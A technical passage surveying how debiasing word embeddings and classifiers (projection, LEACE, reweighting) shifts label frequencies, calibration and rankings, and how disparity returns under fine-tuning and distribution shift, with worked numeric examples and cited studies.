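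If a classifier's weight on the gender component is 4 higher for nurse than for surgeon, this component contributes 4 × (−0.15) = −0.6 to the average log-odds of nurse over surgeon before the edit. Projection removes that contribution, which raises the log-odds by 0.6 and multiplies the odds by e^0.6 = 1.82. If nurse started with a 20% share of the probability, it now has about 31%. Under Bayes' rule, a new class prior that made nurses 1.82 times as common relative to surgeons would have the same effect, although the population hasn't changed.

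Most of this shift is an offset that women and men share. At the group averages in those biographies, the log-odds would rise by 0.55 for women and 0.66 for men.

The number of labels that flip depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose the log-odds follow a normal distribution and 20% of biographies start above zero, where the classifier outputs "nurse". Adding 0.6 to the log-odds raises that share to 40% if the standard deviation is 1, to 29% if it is 2, and to 24% if it is 4.

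The rescaling step in hard debiasing multiplies scores. If the intercept bₖ is zero, stretching a word's vector by 15% would lower a probability from 20% to 17%, but the 0.3% stretch of a typical occupation word has a negligible effect.

### Restoring the overall frequencies

The average shift is easy to undo. One way is to add the lost amount, (wₖ·g) E[x·g], to each label's intercept, which requires a sample of documents but not their labels. Another is to remove only each vector's deviation from the mean along g, replacing x with x − ((x − μ)·g)g, where μ is the average document vector. This keeps the average vector at μ, so every linear score keeps its average.

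The LEACE formula includes a correction that keeps the average vector unchanged. The proof in *LEACE* shows that this correction also makes the edit as small as possible, because moving the average vector by c would add ‖c‖² to the average squared distance between old and new vectors.

Neither correction preserves the spread of the scores. If the log-odds average −1.68 with a standard deviation of 2, 20% of documents have scores above zero. If erasure lowers the standard deviation to 1.8 without changing the average, the share falls to 17.5%.

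Refitting the intercept on labelled data handles both problems, at least for the predicted probabilities. For one example with predicted probability p and true label y (1 or 0), the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the intercept is p − y. At the minimum these derivatives add up to zero:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

The average predicted probability therefore equals the label's frequency in the training data, however debiasing changes the vectors. With softmax, the same holds for every label. The equality fails if training penalizes large intercepts, and it does not determine exactly which labels the classifier outputs. For example, if 16% of the training biographies are of nurses and the classifier gives every biography a 16% probability of "nurse", the average is correct, but the classifier never outputs "nurse" if another label is always more probable.

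When training doesn't penalize the weights, a similar equation holds for them, Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0. If some weighted sum of the coordinates equals 1 for women and 0 for men, the average predicted probability also matches the label frequency within each gender. Linear erasure removes any such weighted sum. After refitting, the classifier's average probability still matches the overall label frequency, but it no longer has to match the frequency within each gender.

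### Losing the group priors

De-Arteaga and colleagues' gender swaps show that their word-presence classifier relied on group priors. They looked at biographies that it labelled correctly only after they swapped the gendered words. Before the swap, it had labelled 14.7% of the female rappers in this set as models and 7.1% of the male paralegals as attorneys.

An invented example shows what happens when a classifier loses information about gender. In a population that is half women and half men, nurses make up 30% of the women and 2% of the men, or 16% overall. For both genders, 80% of nurses' biographies and 20% of other people's mention hospital care, so a mention multiplies the odds that someone is a nurse by 4.

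A classifier with access to gender starts from the prior for each group. For a woman whose biography mentions hospital care, the odds of being a nurse are (0.30 / 0.70) × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 63%. For a man whose biography also mentions it, they are (0.02 / 0.98) × 4 = 0.08, or 7.5%. A classifier that can't infer gender must use the pooled prior, which gives both of them odds of (0.16 / 0.84) × 4 = 0.76, or 43%. At a threshold of 50%, the first classifier labels only the woman a nurse, and the second labels neither.

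The table extends the calculation to the whole population. In the second row, the classifier has a proxy that indicates the correct gender 75% of the time and is otherwise unrelated to occupation.

| Gender information, threshold | Women labelled nurse | Men labelled nurse | True positive rate, women / men | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 50% | 38% | 0% | 80% / 0% | 89% |
| Proxy, 50% | 28.5% | 5% | 60% / 20% | 85.5% |
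| None, 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% | 84% |
| None, 40% | 38% | 21% | 80% / 80% | 80% |

In the third row, the classifier satisfies equality of opportunity and demographic parity because it never outputs "nurse". When the threshold is lowered to 40%, it outputs "nurse" again. Women and men still have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the rates at which they receive the label differ by 17 percentage points instead of 38.

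However, calibration within groups gets worse. A classifier is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 43% of the members given a 43% probability of a label have that label. Here, among people given 43%, 63% of the women and 7.5% of the men have the label. The blind classifier's average predicted probability of nurse is 16%, which matches the actual share of nurses overall, but the average is 19% for women, of whom 30% are nurses, and 13% for men, of whom 2% are.

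Real systems are usually closer to the second row, because proxies remain. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender in 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy before turning the documents into vectors. They then tested how well a model could predict gender. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, was 99.6% with the original text and 81.3% with the redacted text, where guessing would give 50%.

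They also derived how much bias such information lets through. They added simulated bias to the applicants' scores, raising men's by b points on average and lowering women's by the same amount. If a model predicts these scores as well as its vectors allow, then making an application look male instead of female changes the prediction by

(the change with unbiased scores) + 2b × (the change in the estimated probability that the applicant is a man).

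The last factor was 0.91 for the original text, so the model would inherit nearly all the bias. Redaction sets the factor to zero by construction, because it makes the male and female versions of an application identical. This audit therefore cannot detect the remaining proxies, and a model trained on redacted text can still reproduce bias through them.

### What researchers have measured on text

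In the most direct test on word embeddings, Sugino and Itoh hard-debiased word2vec vectors from the Japanese Wikipedia. They then found the original word nearest to each edited vector and passed that word to an unchanged BERT classifier with five categories. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 85.5%. The classifier relabeled many politics words as entertainment and many science words as politics or entertainment, while entertainment and sports words mostly kept their labels.

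Entertainment was the largest category, so an edited vector that moves away from its own word may simply be more likely to land near an entertainment word. The shift formula doesn't apply to this pipeline, because looking up the nearest word isn't a linear operation. Sugino and Itoh report the errors within each true category but not the total count of each label after debiasing. Accuracy was 93.3% when each category had its own debiasing strength, so the damage was avoidable.

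*Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* appended words associated with Christianity or Islam to film reviews and measured the change in a sentiment classifier's score, not its predicted label. With the original vectors, the added words changed the score a lot, but in no consistent direction. The mildest setting of SoftWEAT reduced the variance of these changes by a factor of about 5.45 for GloVe. Debiasing of this kind could change the labels of many individual reviews while barely changing the total number of positive ones.

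Experiments on language models more often report the overall frequency of each predicted label. Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models to accept or reject invented university and job applicants whose names suggested their race (*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*). Their BiasScore is 0 when each applicant would get the same decision under names from all four racial groups. They measure the change in the average acceptance rate separately, which is useful because a model that accepts or rejects everyone also scores 0. When a sentence disavowing affirmative action was added to the prompt, Gemma's BiasScore for university admissions fell from 13.5 to 0 because the model rejected everyone. LLaMA's score fell from 14.2 to 0 with a sentence saying it was very important that race play no role, and LLaMA accepted everyone.

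They also edited the models' internal vectors, either deleting the part that encodes race or replacing it with its average over a batch of applicants. Averaging, which erases the variation around the mean, reduced Gemma's BiasScore by 37 to 57%, but changing the prompt format could make the edits fail.

Karvonen and Marks moved the race and gender components to the midpoint between groups in models that screened résumés. With simple prompts, which produced little bias even before this change, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. With realistic prompts, the average rate fell from 39.7% to 32.9% for Mistral Small, barely changed for Gemma-2, and rose from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma-3 12B.

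Correcting bias is unlikely to account for all 13.5 points, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes mainly to it. The largest difference they report between groups, for any combination of model and prompt, is 15 points. If the two groups are equally large, moving both to a rate somewhere in between changes the average by at most 7.5 points. The edit probably also made Gemma-3 12B more likely to accept candidates in general, possibly because the midpoints came from short synthetic texts. If long résumé prompts have a different average component, the edit shifts the average score, as projection to zero does. Nobody has tested this explanation.

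### Selection rates and rankings in tabular data

The broadest evidence that debiasing changes label frequencies comes from classifiers that don't use text. In *Reranking Individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) trained small neural networks on five standard datasets and applied seven bias mitigation methods with default settings. The table shows the share of people who received the favourable label on three of the datasets. That label is a high income in the first column, a prestigious occupation in the second and passing the bar exam in the third.

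| | Adult Income | Dutch Census | Law admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 23.9% | 52.4% | 89.0% |
| No mitigation | 24.7% | 41.6% | 95.4% |
| Learning Fair Representations | 0.5% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Adversarial Debiasing | 16.1% | 30.3% | 96.5% |
| Disparate Impact Remover | 17.4% | 58.6% | 96.1% |
| Meta Fair Classifier | 17.8% | 20.3% | 28.9% |
| Reject Option Classification | 39.3% | 39.5% | 71.1% |
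| Separate group thresholds | 16.7% | 39.6% | 97.9% |

Learning Fair Representations and Adversarial Debiasing are the methods most similar to concept erasure, since both are designed to remove information about the group from what the classifier uses. On Adult Income, Learning Fair Representations achieved almost perfect demographic parity by giving hardly anyone the favourable label. On the Dutch data, it apparently gave everyone the same label, but the published figures are inconsistent about which one. The accuracy of 47.6% matches giving everyone the unfavourable label, while other figures point to the favourable one.

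Goethals and colleagues did no tuning, so their results are poor estimates of what each method could achieve. The results do show that a method can drastically change the selection rate without the fairness score reflecting the change.

The methods also changed the order of people within each group. Goethals and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of people, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On Adult Income, Learning Fair Representations gave tau values of 0.002 for women and 0.034 for men, so its rankings were almost unrelated to the original ones. The values for Adversarial Debiasing were 0.78 and 0.81.

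Projecting the gender component out of word vectors also reranks people. If a classifier gives this component a weight of 4, projection adds 0.80 to the log-odds for a woman whose biography has a component of −0.20, but only 0.32 for one whose component is −0.08. The two components may differ only because the biographies cover different topics.

Reranking people within a gender is justified if the original model misjudged them relative to each other. Goethals and colleagues prove that if it didn't, the best fair decisions can be made by applying a separate threshold to each group's original scores. In their example, a model gives women 90% of the score it gives equally educated men. With a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, a woman passes only if an equally educated man would score at least 0.556. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.45 removes the bias without changing the order within each group.

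The same approach works in the nurse example. If we set the threshold of the classifier with full gender information at 50% for women and 7% for men, it labels as a nurse everyone whose biography mentions hospital care, exactly as the blind classifier does with a threshold of 40%. This doesn't require editing the vectors, but it does require knowing each person's gender when the decision is made. Goethals and colleagues note that treating otherwise identical people differently because of gender may also be illegal.

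### Comparing methods at the same selection rate

A debiasing method can look fairer or more accurate just because it selects fewer people. To rule this out, researchers can adjust each method's threshold so that all methods select the same share. In the nurse example, the fully informed classifier labels 19% of people as nurses. If the blind classifier selected the same number of people at random from those whose biographies mention hospital care, it would find 51% of the nurses of each gender. Its true positive rates of 0% at one threshold and 80% at another mostly reflect how many people it selects.

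Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, made such a comparison with about two million US mortgage applications. Tenev randomly changed approvals to denials for Hispanic or Latino applicants until their denial rate had doubled, then trained models on the altered decisions. Every model's threshold gave an overall denial rate of about 7.2%, the same as in the altered data. The AUC in the last column measures how well the models' scores predict the original decisions.

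| | Denied, Hispanic or Latino | Denied, others | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity left out | 17.3% | 6.4% | 0.784 |
| Penalty on association with ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% | 0.704 |
| Average prediction over ethnicities | 13.5% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Most favourable prediction | 13.6% | 6.7% | 0.785 |
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |

Leaving ethnicity out removed little of the added bias, because the model used the other variables as proxies for ethnicity. The penalty gave the smallest difference between groups, but it also gave the least accurate ranking and identified the fewest applicants whom lenders had originally denied. The results have no confidence intervals, though only the penalty's AUC differs clearly from the others.

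Averaging a model's predictions over the groups can change the overall frequency of a label. In the nurse example, the average of 63% and 7.5% is 35%, not the pooled 43%. Over the whole population, the averaged predictions give a share of nurses of 14% instead of 16%. Tenev suggests rescaling the predictions to correct this.

When the share of people selected is fixed, debiasing can only change who is selected. *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes* (Bower, Niss and colleagues, 2018) puts hard debiasing's projection in a regression framework and uses a related method to remove race from data on criminal defendants. The paper's model flagged defendants whose predicted risk of reoffending was above the median. Before debiasing, it missed 50% of the white defendants who reoffended and 23% of the Black defendants who did; afterward, it missed 31%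 and 35%. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, it wrongly flagged 22% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants before debiasing, and 42% and 27% afterward. The racial gap in missed reoffenders nearly closed, but the gap in wrongful flags reversed, and accuracy fell from 67% to 65%.

Isley and colleagues held admissions at 20% of applicants. If the text vectors contained no gender information, the model would admit women and men at the same rate (demographic parity), even if the women were better qualified on average. When the researchers made every coordinate of the vectors uncorrelated with gender, the model admitted applicants with lower true scores than their own method did, which replaces the vectors with 396 measures that admissions staff consider relevant, such as coursework and work experience. The test somewhat favours their method because the true scores came from the same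 admissions office.

With 28 occupations, the equivalent of a common threshold is to adjust each label's intercept until the classifier predicts that label equally often under every method. Experiments on Bias in Bios generally compare TPR gaps without matching these frequencies, so part of a smaller gap may come from a change in how often the classifier predicts rare labels.

Someone still has to choose the target frequency. Tenev's common denial rate of 7.2% includes the simulated bias, since lenders had originally denied 6.5% of applicants. At that rate, even a model that ranked applicants perfectly would deny about 14,000 too many of the two million. Refitting an intercept has the same weakness, because it reproduces the training data's label frequencies even if biased decisions produced them or the population has since changed.

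## How disparity returns when the classifier meets new data

Most of the experiments so far tested a classifier on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. Once the classifier is in use, the text contains different words, developers train the model further, and the mix of people changes. Each of these changes can bring back a disparity that debiasing had removed.

### Words the edit never reached

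Bolukbasi and colleagues drew their hand-made list of gender-specific words from lower-case words, so it contained no first names. The classifier that extends the list may label a name gender-specific, which leaves its whole gender component in place. If the classifier labels it neutral, the name loses that component but keeps everything else that distinguishes it.

In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) examined the hard-debiased Google News vectors with a method that needs no list of gendered words. It sorts first names into 12 clusters and the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 topics. For each name cluster and topic, it picks the three words most associated with the names, then checks whether the association is stronger than in 10,000 random rotations of the names against the words. After debiasing, the name clusters still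 differed strongly by gender, but the most gendered clusters had far fewer significant associations with other words.

Names also carry attributes that a gender edit doesn't address. *What's in a Name?* (2019) clustered the unedited vectors of the names in Bias in Bios and found clusters of mostly female, mostly non-white and mostly Asian names.

A name can affect a prediction even if it never appeared in the classifier's training data. In the three-dimensional example, neutralized *nurse* and *engineer* differ only in the second coordinate, so a classifier for the two jobs would put weight on that coordinate. Suppose *Mary* has the neutralized vector (0, 0.50, 0.87) and *John* has (0, −0.50, 0.87). Changing *John* to *Mary* in a ten-word biography raises the average second coordinate by 0.1. If the classifier gives that coordinate a weight of 10, the odds of nurse over engineer rise by a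 factor of e, about 2.7.

Debiasing can also miss misspelled words. A common misspelling of *grandmother* has its own vector, and because it isn't on the list of pairs, even strong debiasing doesn't equalize it with *grandfather*. FastText can also build vectors for words absent from its training data. If developers edited only the stored word vectors, these new vectors are not debiased.

Longer word lists help somewhat. *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT* (2019) found that expanded lists, which included names, debiased static embeddings better, but the results for contextual embeddings were less clear. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found that a gender direction computed from names works as well as one computed from word pairs. It also used names for ethnic groups, which have no natural word pairs. But someone still has to choose the words, and *[Re]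 Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) re-examined an earlier warning that such lists can be biased themselves and need checking. A list of American names will also miss many of the names in another country's applications.

### Further training relearns the association

Strong debiasing gives *he* and *she* the same vector, but they still have separate rows in the embedding table. If training can update the table, the task data will make the two vectors differ again.

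Take a classifier that averages the n word vectors of a biography and chooses between nurse and surgeon. Let d be the nurse weights minus the surgeon weights, p the predicted probability of nurse, and y the true label (1 for a nurse, 0 for a surgeon). One step of gradient descent on the logistic loss moves each word in the biography by

(η/n)(y − p)d,

where η is the step size. In Bias in Bios, nurses make up 89.5% of the women in these two occupations, 13.0% of the men and 58.2% of everyone. While the classifier gives both genders an average probability of 58.2%, the factor y − p averages +0.31 for biographies containing *she* and −0.45 for those containing *he*. The two vectors therefore move in opposite directions along d. The pull on each pronoun stops roughly when the average prediction for that gender matches its actual share of nurses. Prost and colleagues prevented this by freezing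 the vectors.

Developers usually train language models further. In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary BERT with a version that other researchers had already debiased for gender. They trained both models on each of two tasks, occupation prediction and PAN16 (predicting mentions in tweets). They had removed explicit gender words from the text. For training, they used adapters, which are small added layers that learn while the original weights stay fixed. The gender columns give the balanced accuracy of a probe, for which chance is 50%.

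| | Occupation accuracy | Gender recovered | PAN16 accuracy | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.3% | 67.0% | 92.4% | 70.7% |
| Debiased BERT | 84.1% | 64.5% | 88.2% | 73.7% |
| Ordinary BERT with class-wise regularization | 84.0% | 59.2% | 91.3% | 54.4% |

After task training, the debiased model leaked slightly less information about gender than the ordinary one on biographies and more on tweets. The study doesn't report leakage before task training, so we can't tell how much of this information the adapters learned and how much remained after the earlier debiasing. That debiasing was also meant to make performance fair, which doesn't require hiding gender.

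The last row is Masoudian and colleagues' own method, which needs no gender labels. During task training, it penalizes the distance between each document's vector and the average vector of its class. If the vectors for all nurses' biographies lie near the same point, those for female and male nurses can differ only slightly.

A rough calculation from the usual counts in Bias in Bios gives a balanced accuracy of about 61% for predicting gender from occupation alone. The method's 59.2% is therefore about as low as a probe should score on a representation that identifies occupations. With RoBERTa the probe scored only 55.6%, which suggests that it missed some of the gender information in the representation.

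Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, measured the classifier's errors instead of leakage. They debiased RoBERTa's embeddings by subtracting each vector's projection on a bias subspace, then fine-tuned the model on biographies without pronouns. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to label male surgeons correctly as female surgeons. Even when they subtracted 50 times the projection, the gaps across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with the original gaps. For a model trained from random weights, without pre-training, the correlation was 0.93.

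In a regression, the disparity was more strongly related to the fine-tuning data than to the model's prior associations. A 10% increase in the share of women in an occupation corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Weakening the model's prior association by the amount that debiasing had weakened it for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%.

Pre-training mattered more in their second task, detecting toxic comments. The fine-tuned model labelled the word *gay* on its own as toxic. Deleting every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data left the pattern of bias almost unchanged in the pre-trained model (a correlation of 0.93), but removed the pattern in a model without pre-training. A pre-trained model can therefore have an association that is absent from its fine-tuning data.

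Steed and colleagues also found that balancing women and men within each occupation hardly changed the gaps. This seems to conflict with Orgad and colleagues' finding that balancing the data greatly weakened the correlation between gaps and the share of women. The results may differ because Orgad and colleagues left the pronouns in, so balancing could stop the model from using them, while Steed and colleagues had only proxies left to balance.

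When Orgad and colleagues retrained the final layer on the original biographies, the amount of bias that returned depended on how easily a probe could extract gender:

| Data used for fine-tuning | Compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbed text | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
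| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The model from which gender was easiest to extract looked slightly fairer than the original before retraining and less fair afterwards. Reusing a "debiased" model for another task carries this risk because a new task needs a new final layer.

Debiasing sometimes survives further training. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) report in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that mitigating bias in one round of fine-tuning can reduce it in later tasks. *GRADIEND* (2025) applied its debiasing method before or after fine-tuning on a pronoun-resolution task. GPT-2 lost the benefit when it was fine-tuned after debiasing, while DistilBERT kept it. For most other models, fine-tuning alone reduced the bias scores and the method added little.

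Many current systems use prompts instead of fine-tuning, so no task data overwrites what the model learned earlier. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that gender bias in pre-trained models correlated strongly with gender bias in the same models when prompted, and that none of the prompt-based debiasing methods tested consistently reduced the transfer. The case for correcting the pre-trained model is therefore stronger for prompted systems than Steed and colleagues' results imply.

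### When the mix of groups and labels changes

A classifier can also become unfair without any new words or training. If b is a group's base rate, the share of its members who truly have the label, the classifier gives the label to a share

TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

of that group, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.1 for both groups. With a base rate of 30%, each group gets the label 31% of the time. If one group's base rate rises to 50%, its share becomes 45%. Demographic parity breaks, while equality of opportunity still holds. The label also becomes more reliable for that group, because the share of positive predictions that are correct rises from 77% to 89%.

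Equality of opportunity can also fail if the mix of people within a label changes. Say a classifier finds 90% of surgeons whose biographies describe operations and 50% of those whose biographies describe teaching. If three quarters of each gender's biographies describe operations and the rest describe teaching, the true positive rate is 80% for both. On a university website where three quarters of the women's biographies describe teaching and the men's mix stays the same, the women's rate falls to 60%.

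Concept erasure can even create a difference where none existed. In a hypothetical example, one coordinate is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else, and another encodes gender perfectly. In the training data, 30% of women and 2% of men are nurses, and the two groups are equally large. LEACE lowers the first coordinate by 0.14 for every woman and raises it by 0.14 for every man, so both averages become 0.16. Applying the same map to a population in which 16% of each gender are nurses changes the averages from 0.16 for both to 0.02 for women and 0.30 for men.

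Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, describe such changes by the correlation ρ between label and group. With two labels and two groups,

ρ = (b₁ − b₀) × σ(z) / σ(y),

where σ(z) and σ(y) are the standard deviations of the group and label indicators. In the example with equally large groups, ρ rises from 0 to 0.20 when one base rate goes from 30% to 50%. Roh and colleagues show that a higher correlation worsens the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity, so the best compromise for the training data is generally not the best one for the new data. Their remedy is to estimate the new correlation from a small sample of labels and groups, resample the training data to match it, and then apply an ordinary fairness method.

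### Why no fixed representation can guarantee fairness

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no edit made in advance can rule out these failures. They consider people divided into two groups, A and D, and a fixed representation of each person. The representation counts as fair if every yes-or-no classifier built on it is fair, including one built by someone who wants to discriminate. A supplier of "fair" vectors would need to promise to meet this demanding standard if anyone may use the vectors for any purpose.

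The proof for demographic parity starts with any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same answer. Some member of A and some member of D must get different answers from it. If everyone in A gets the same answer, then someone in D gets the other one. If A contains both answers, then any member of D gets a different answer from someone in A. In a population where half the people are like the chosen member of A and half are like the chosen member of D, one group always gets "yes" and the other always gets "no". So any representation that allows a non-constant classifier is unfair for some population.

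Earlier methods avoid this result because their designers know the population on which they will measure fairness. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank whose training data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a branch has 80 and 37 applicants. The example is misleading because demographic parity compares the rate within each group, and changing only the groups' sizes does not change those rates. The proof instead relies on changing which members of each group apply.

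That change is as extreme as possible, so the theorem doesn't predict how large a real disparity will be. If the population within each group changes by at most δ in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event), the gap in positive predictions can grow by at most 2δ. Someone who can put an upper bound on how much the population will change can therefore guarantee a limit on how much the gap will grow.

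Another of their theorems covers a change of task with the population fixed. If a representation allows perfect classifiers for two different tasks, and the groups' base rates differ in at least one of them, then some classifier built on the representation violates equalized odds for one of the tasks. Equalized odds requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups.

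The proof applies each task's perfect classifier to the other task. If the representation were fair, the labels of the first task would predict those of the second equally well in both groups, and vice versa. These two sets of conditional probabilities determine how often each combination of labels occurs, so the combinations, and therefore the base rates, would be equally common in both groups. The printed theorem omits a necessary exception for the case where the second task's labels are exactly the opposite of the first's, because the conditional probabilities are then all 0 or 1 and do not determine the base rates.

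New data may also come with new features. Lechner and colleagues show that two features can each be fair alone and completely unfair together. For example, the first could be a coin flip, and the second could equal the first for women and its opposite for men. Neither feature alone gives any information about gender, but the two together identify it exactly, because they match for women and differ for men.

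### Debiasing methods under different mixes

Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, compared eight debiasing methods on a fixed test set while varying the training data. For biographies, they shifted the gender mix within each occupation from its original shares to an even split and then to the reverse, so the share of women among nurses went from 90% to 50% to 10%. In a separate series, they also changed how common each occupation was. For tweets labelled happy or sad, they varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English.

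No method was best in every setting. On tweets, reweighting the training examples and penalizing differences in loss between groups and classes did best when the labels were unbalanced. On biographies, adversarial training did best when only the gender mix changed, because it doesn't use the labels and so isn't affected by having 28 of them. INLP, the method closest to editing an embedding, was the only debiasing method whose fairness depended on how stereotyped the training data were, but it did best on a small regression task, predicting how positive Facebook posts are.

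Balanced training data didn't guarantee the fairest result either. An ordinary classifier was less fair when half of the happy tweets were in African-American English than when 40% were. The FairBatch method stopped working when some combination of occupation and gender had almost no examples.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) tested selective classification, in which a system passes its least certain predictions to a person, on two kinds of test set. One had the same stereotyped mix as the training data, and the other had groups of equal size within each label. On tweets, debiasing reduced accuracy and made selective classification worse on the stereotyped test set, but improved both on the balanced one. Inferring mood from dialect raises a classifier's accuracy when the two are correlated in the test data as they were in training,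 and lowers it otherwise.

On the stereotyped test set of biographies, balancing the training data by resampling lowered accuracy by only 0.9% in relative terms. But it increased errors among the predictions the system kept rather than passed to a person by more than 25%, averaged over all rejection rates. On the balanced test set, resampling barely hurt performance. The ranking of methods also depended on how many predictions the system rejected. A method that penalized loss differences was about as fair as the others when the system rejected nothing, but much less fair than the others and the undebiased model once it rejected 15% of predictions.

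Debiasing could also make it harder to notice that the data had changed. Developers often treat a classifier's low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar text. On tweets, all seven debiasing methods made this signal less reliable, and INLP lowered its ROC-AUC by about 17 points. Most of the methods had much less effect on a detector that measures how unusual a document's internal vector is.

### Correcting only suspect predictions

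In later work, Kuzmin and colleagues proposed selective debiasing, which requires no retraining of the classifier. The system computes each prediction twice, once normally and once after LEACE has erased the protected attribute inside the classifier. It measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

B = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / p̂_c),

where p_c is the original probability of label c and p̂_c the one after erasure. If erasure changes 90% to 85% on a two-label task, B is 0.01. If it changes 90% to 50%, B is 0.37. The system uses the erased version only when B exceeds a threshold chosen on validation data.

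The table gives fairness, then accuracy, for LEACE applied to every layer of the classifier's head. Fairness is 100 when the groups' true positive rates are equal.

| Test data | No debiasing | LEACE on all predictions | LEACE on suspect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, stereotyped mix | 61.8 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 66.8 | 77.2 / 71.8 |
| Tweets, balanced mix | 69.5 / 71.9 | 77.6 / 73.0 | 87.5 / 73.7 |
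| Two occupations, stereotyped mix | 90.4 / 96.7 | 77.3 / 64.0 | 96.7 / 93.2 |
| Two occupations, balanced mix | 89.7 / 92.4 | 74.8 / 63.8 | 97.5 / 90.6 |

Selective debiasing was fairer and more accurate in all four tests than erasing everywhere, and it came close to methods that retrain the classifier. It also needed only 20% of the training data to fit LEACE. As before, accuracy rose on the balanced tweets but fell on the stereotyped ones.

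The method can miss biased predictions on new data. B measures how much LEACE changes a prediction, so a prediction that relies on an unfamiliar name or another proxy outside the erased directions gets a low score and is treated as unbiased. The threshold also comes from validation data and may be wrong for another population.

### What a test for returning disparity needs

A useful test measures the complete system after its last round of training, since scores for the embedding or the original model can be out of date by then. If others will reuse the representation, evaluators should also retrain a final layer on ordinary, unbalanced data, as Orgad and colleagues did, and compare the gaps before and after retraining.

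The test texts should contain names, spellings and gendered terms that were not on the debiasing lists. Comparing documents that differ only in these terms shows whether the terms affect the prediction. This comparison can't detect proxies in the rest of the text, so the test also needs real documents with known groups and labels. It should include both the expected mix and a balanced one, and report base rates, positive predictions and both error rates for each group. A change in the base rates alone would explain a new gap in positive predictions, but not a new gap in true positive rates. If the system will pass uncertain cases to people, the test should measure fairness at the same rejection rate.

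Detecting a change in base rates takes much less data than detecting a change in error rates. For a standard test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, about 90 people per group are enough to distinguish base rates of 30% and 50%. Distinguishing true positive rates of 80% and 75% takes about 1,100 people in each group who actually have the label. Only 1.1% of the women in Bias in Bios are surgeons, so getting 1,100 female surgeons would take a random sample of about 100,000 women's biographies.
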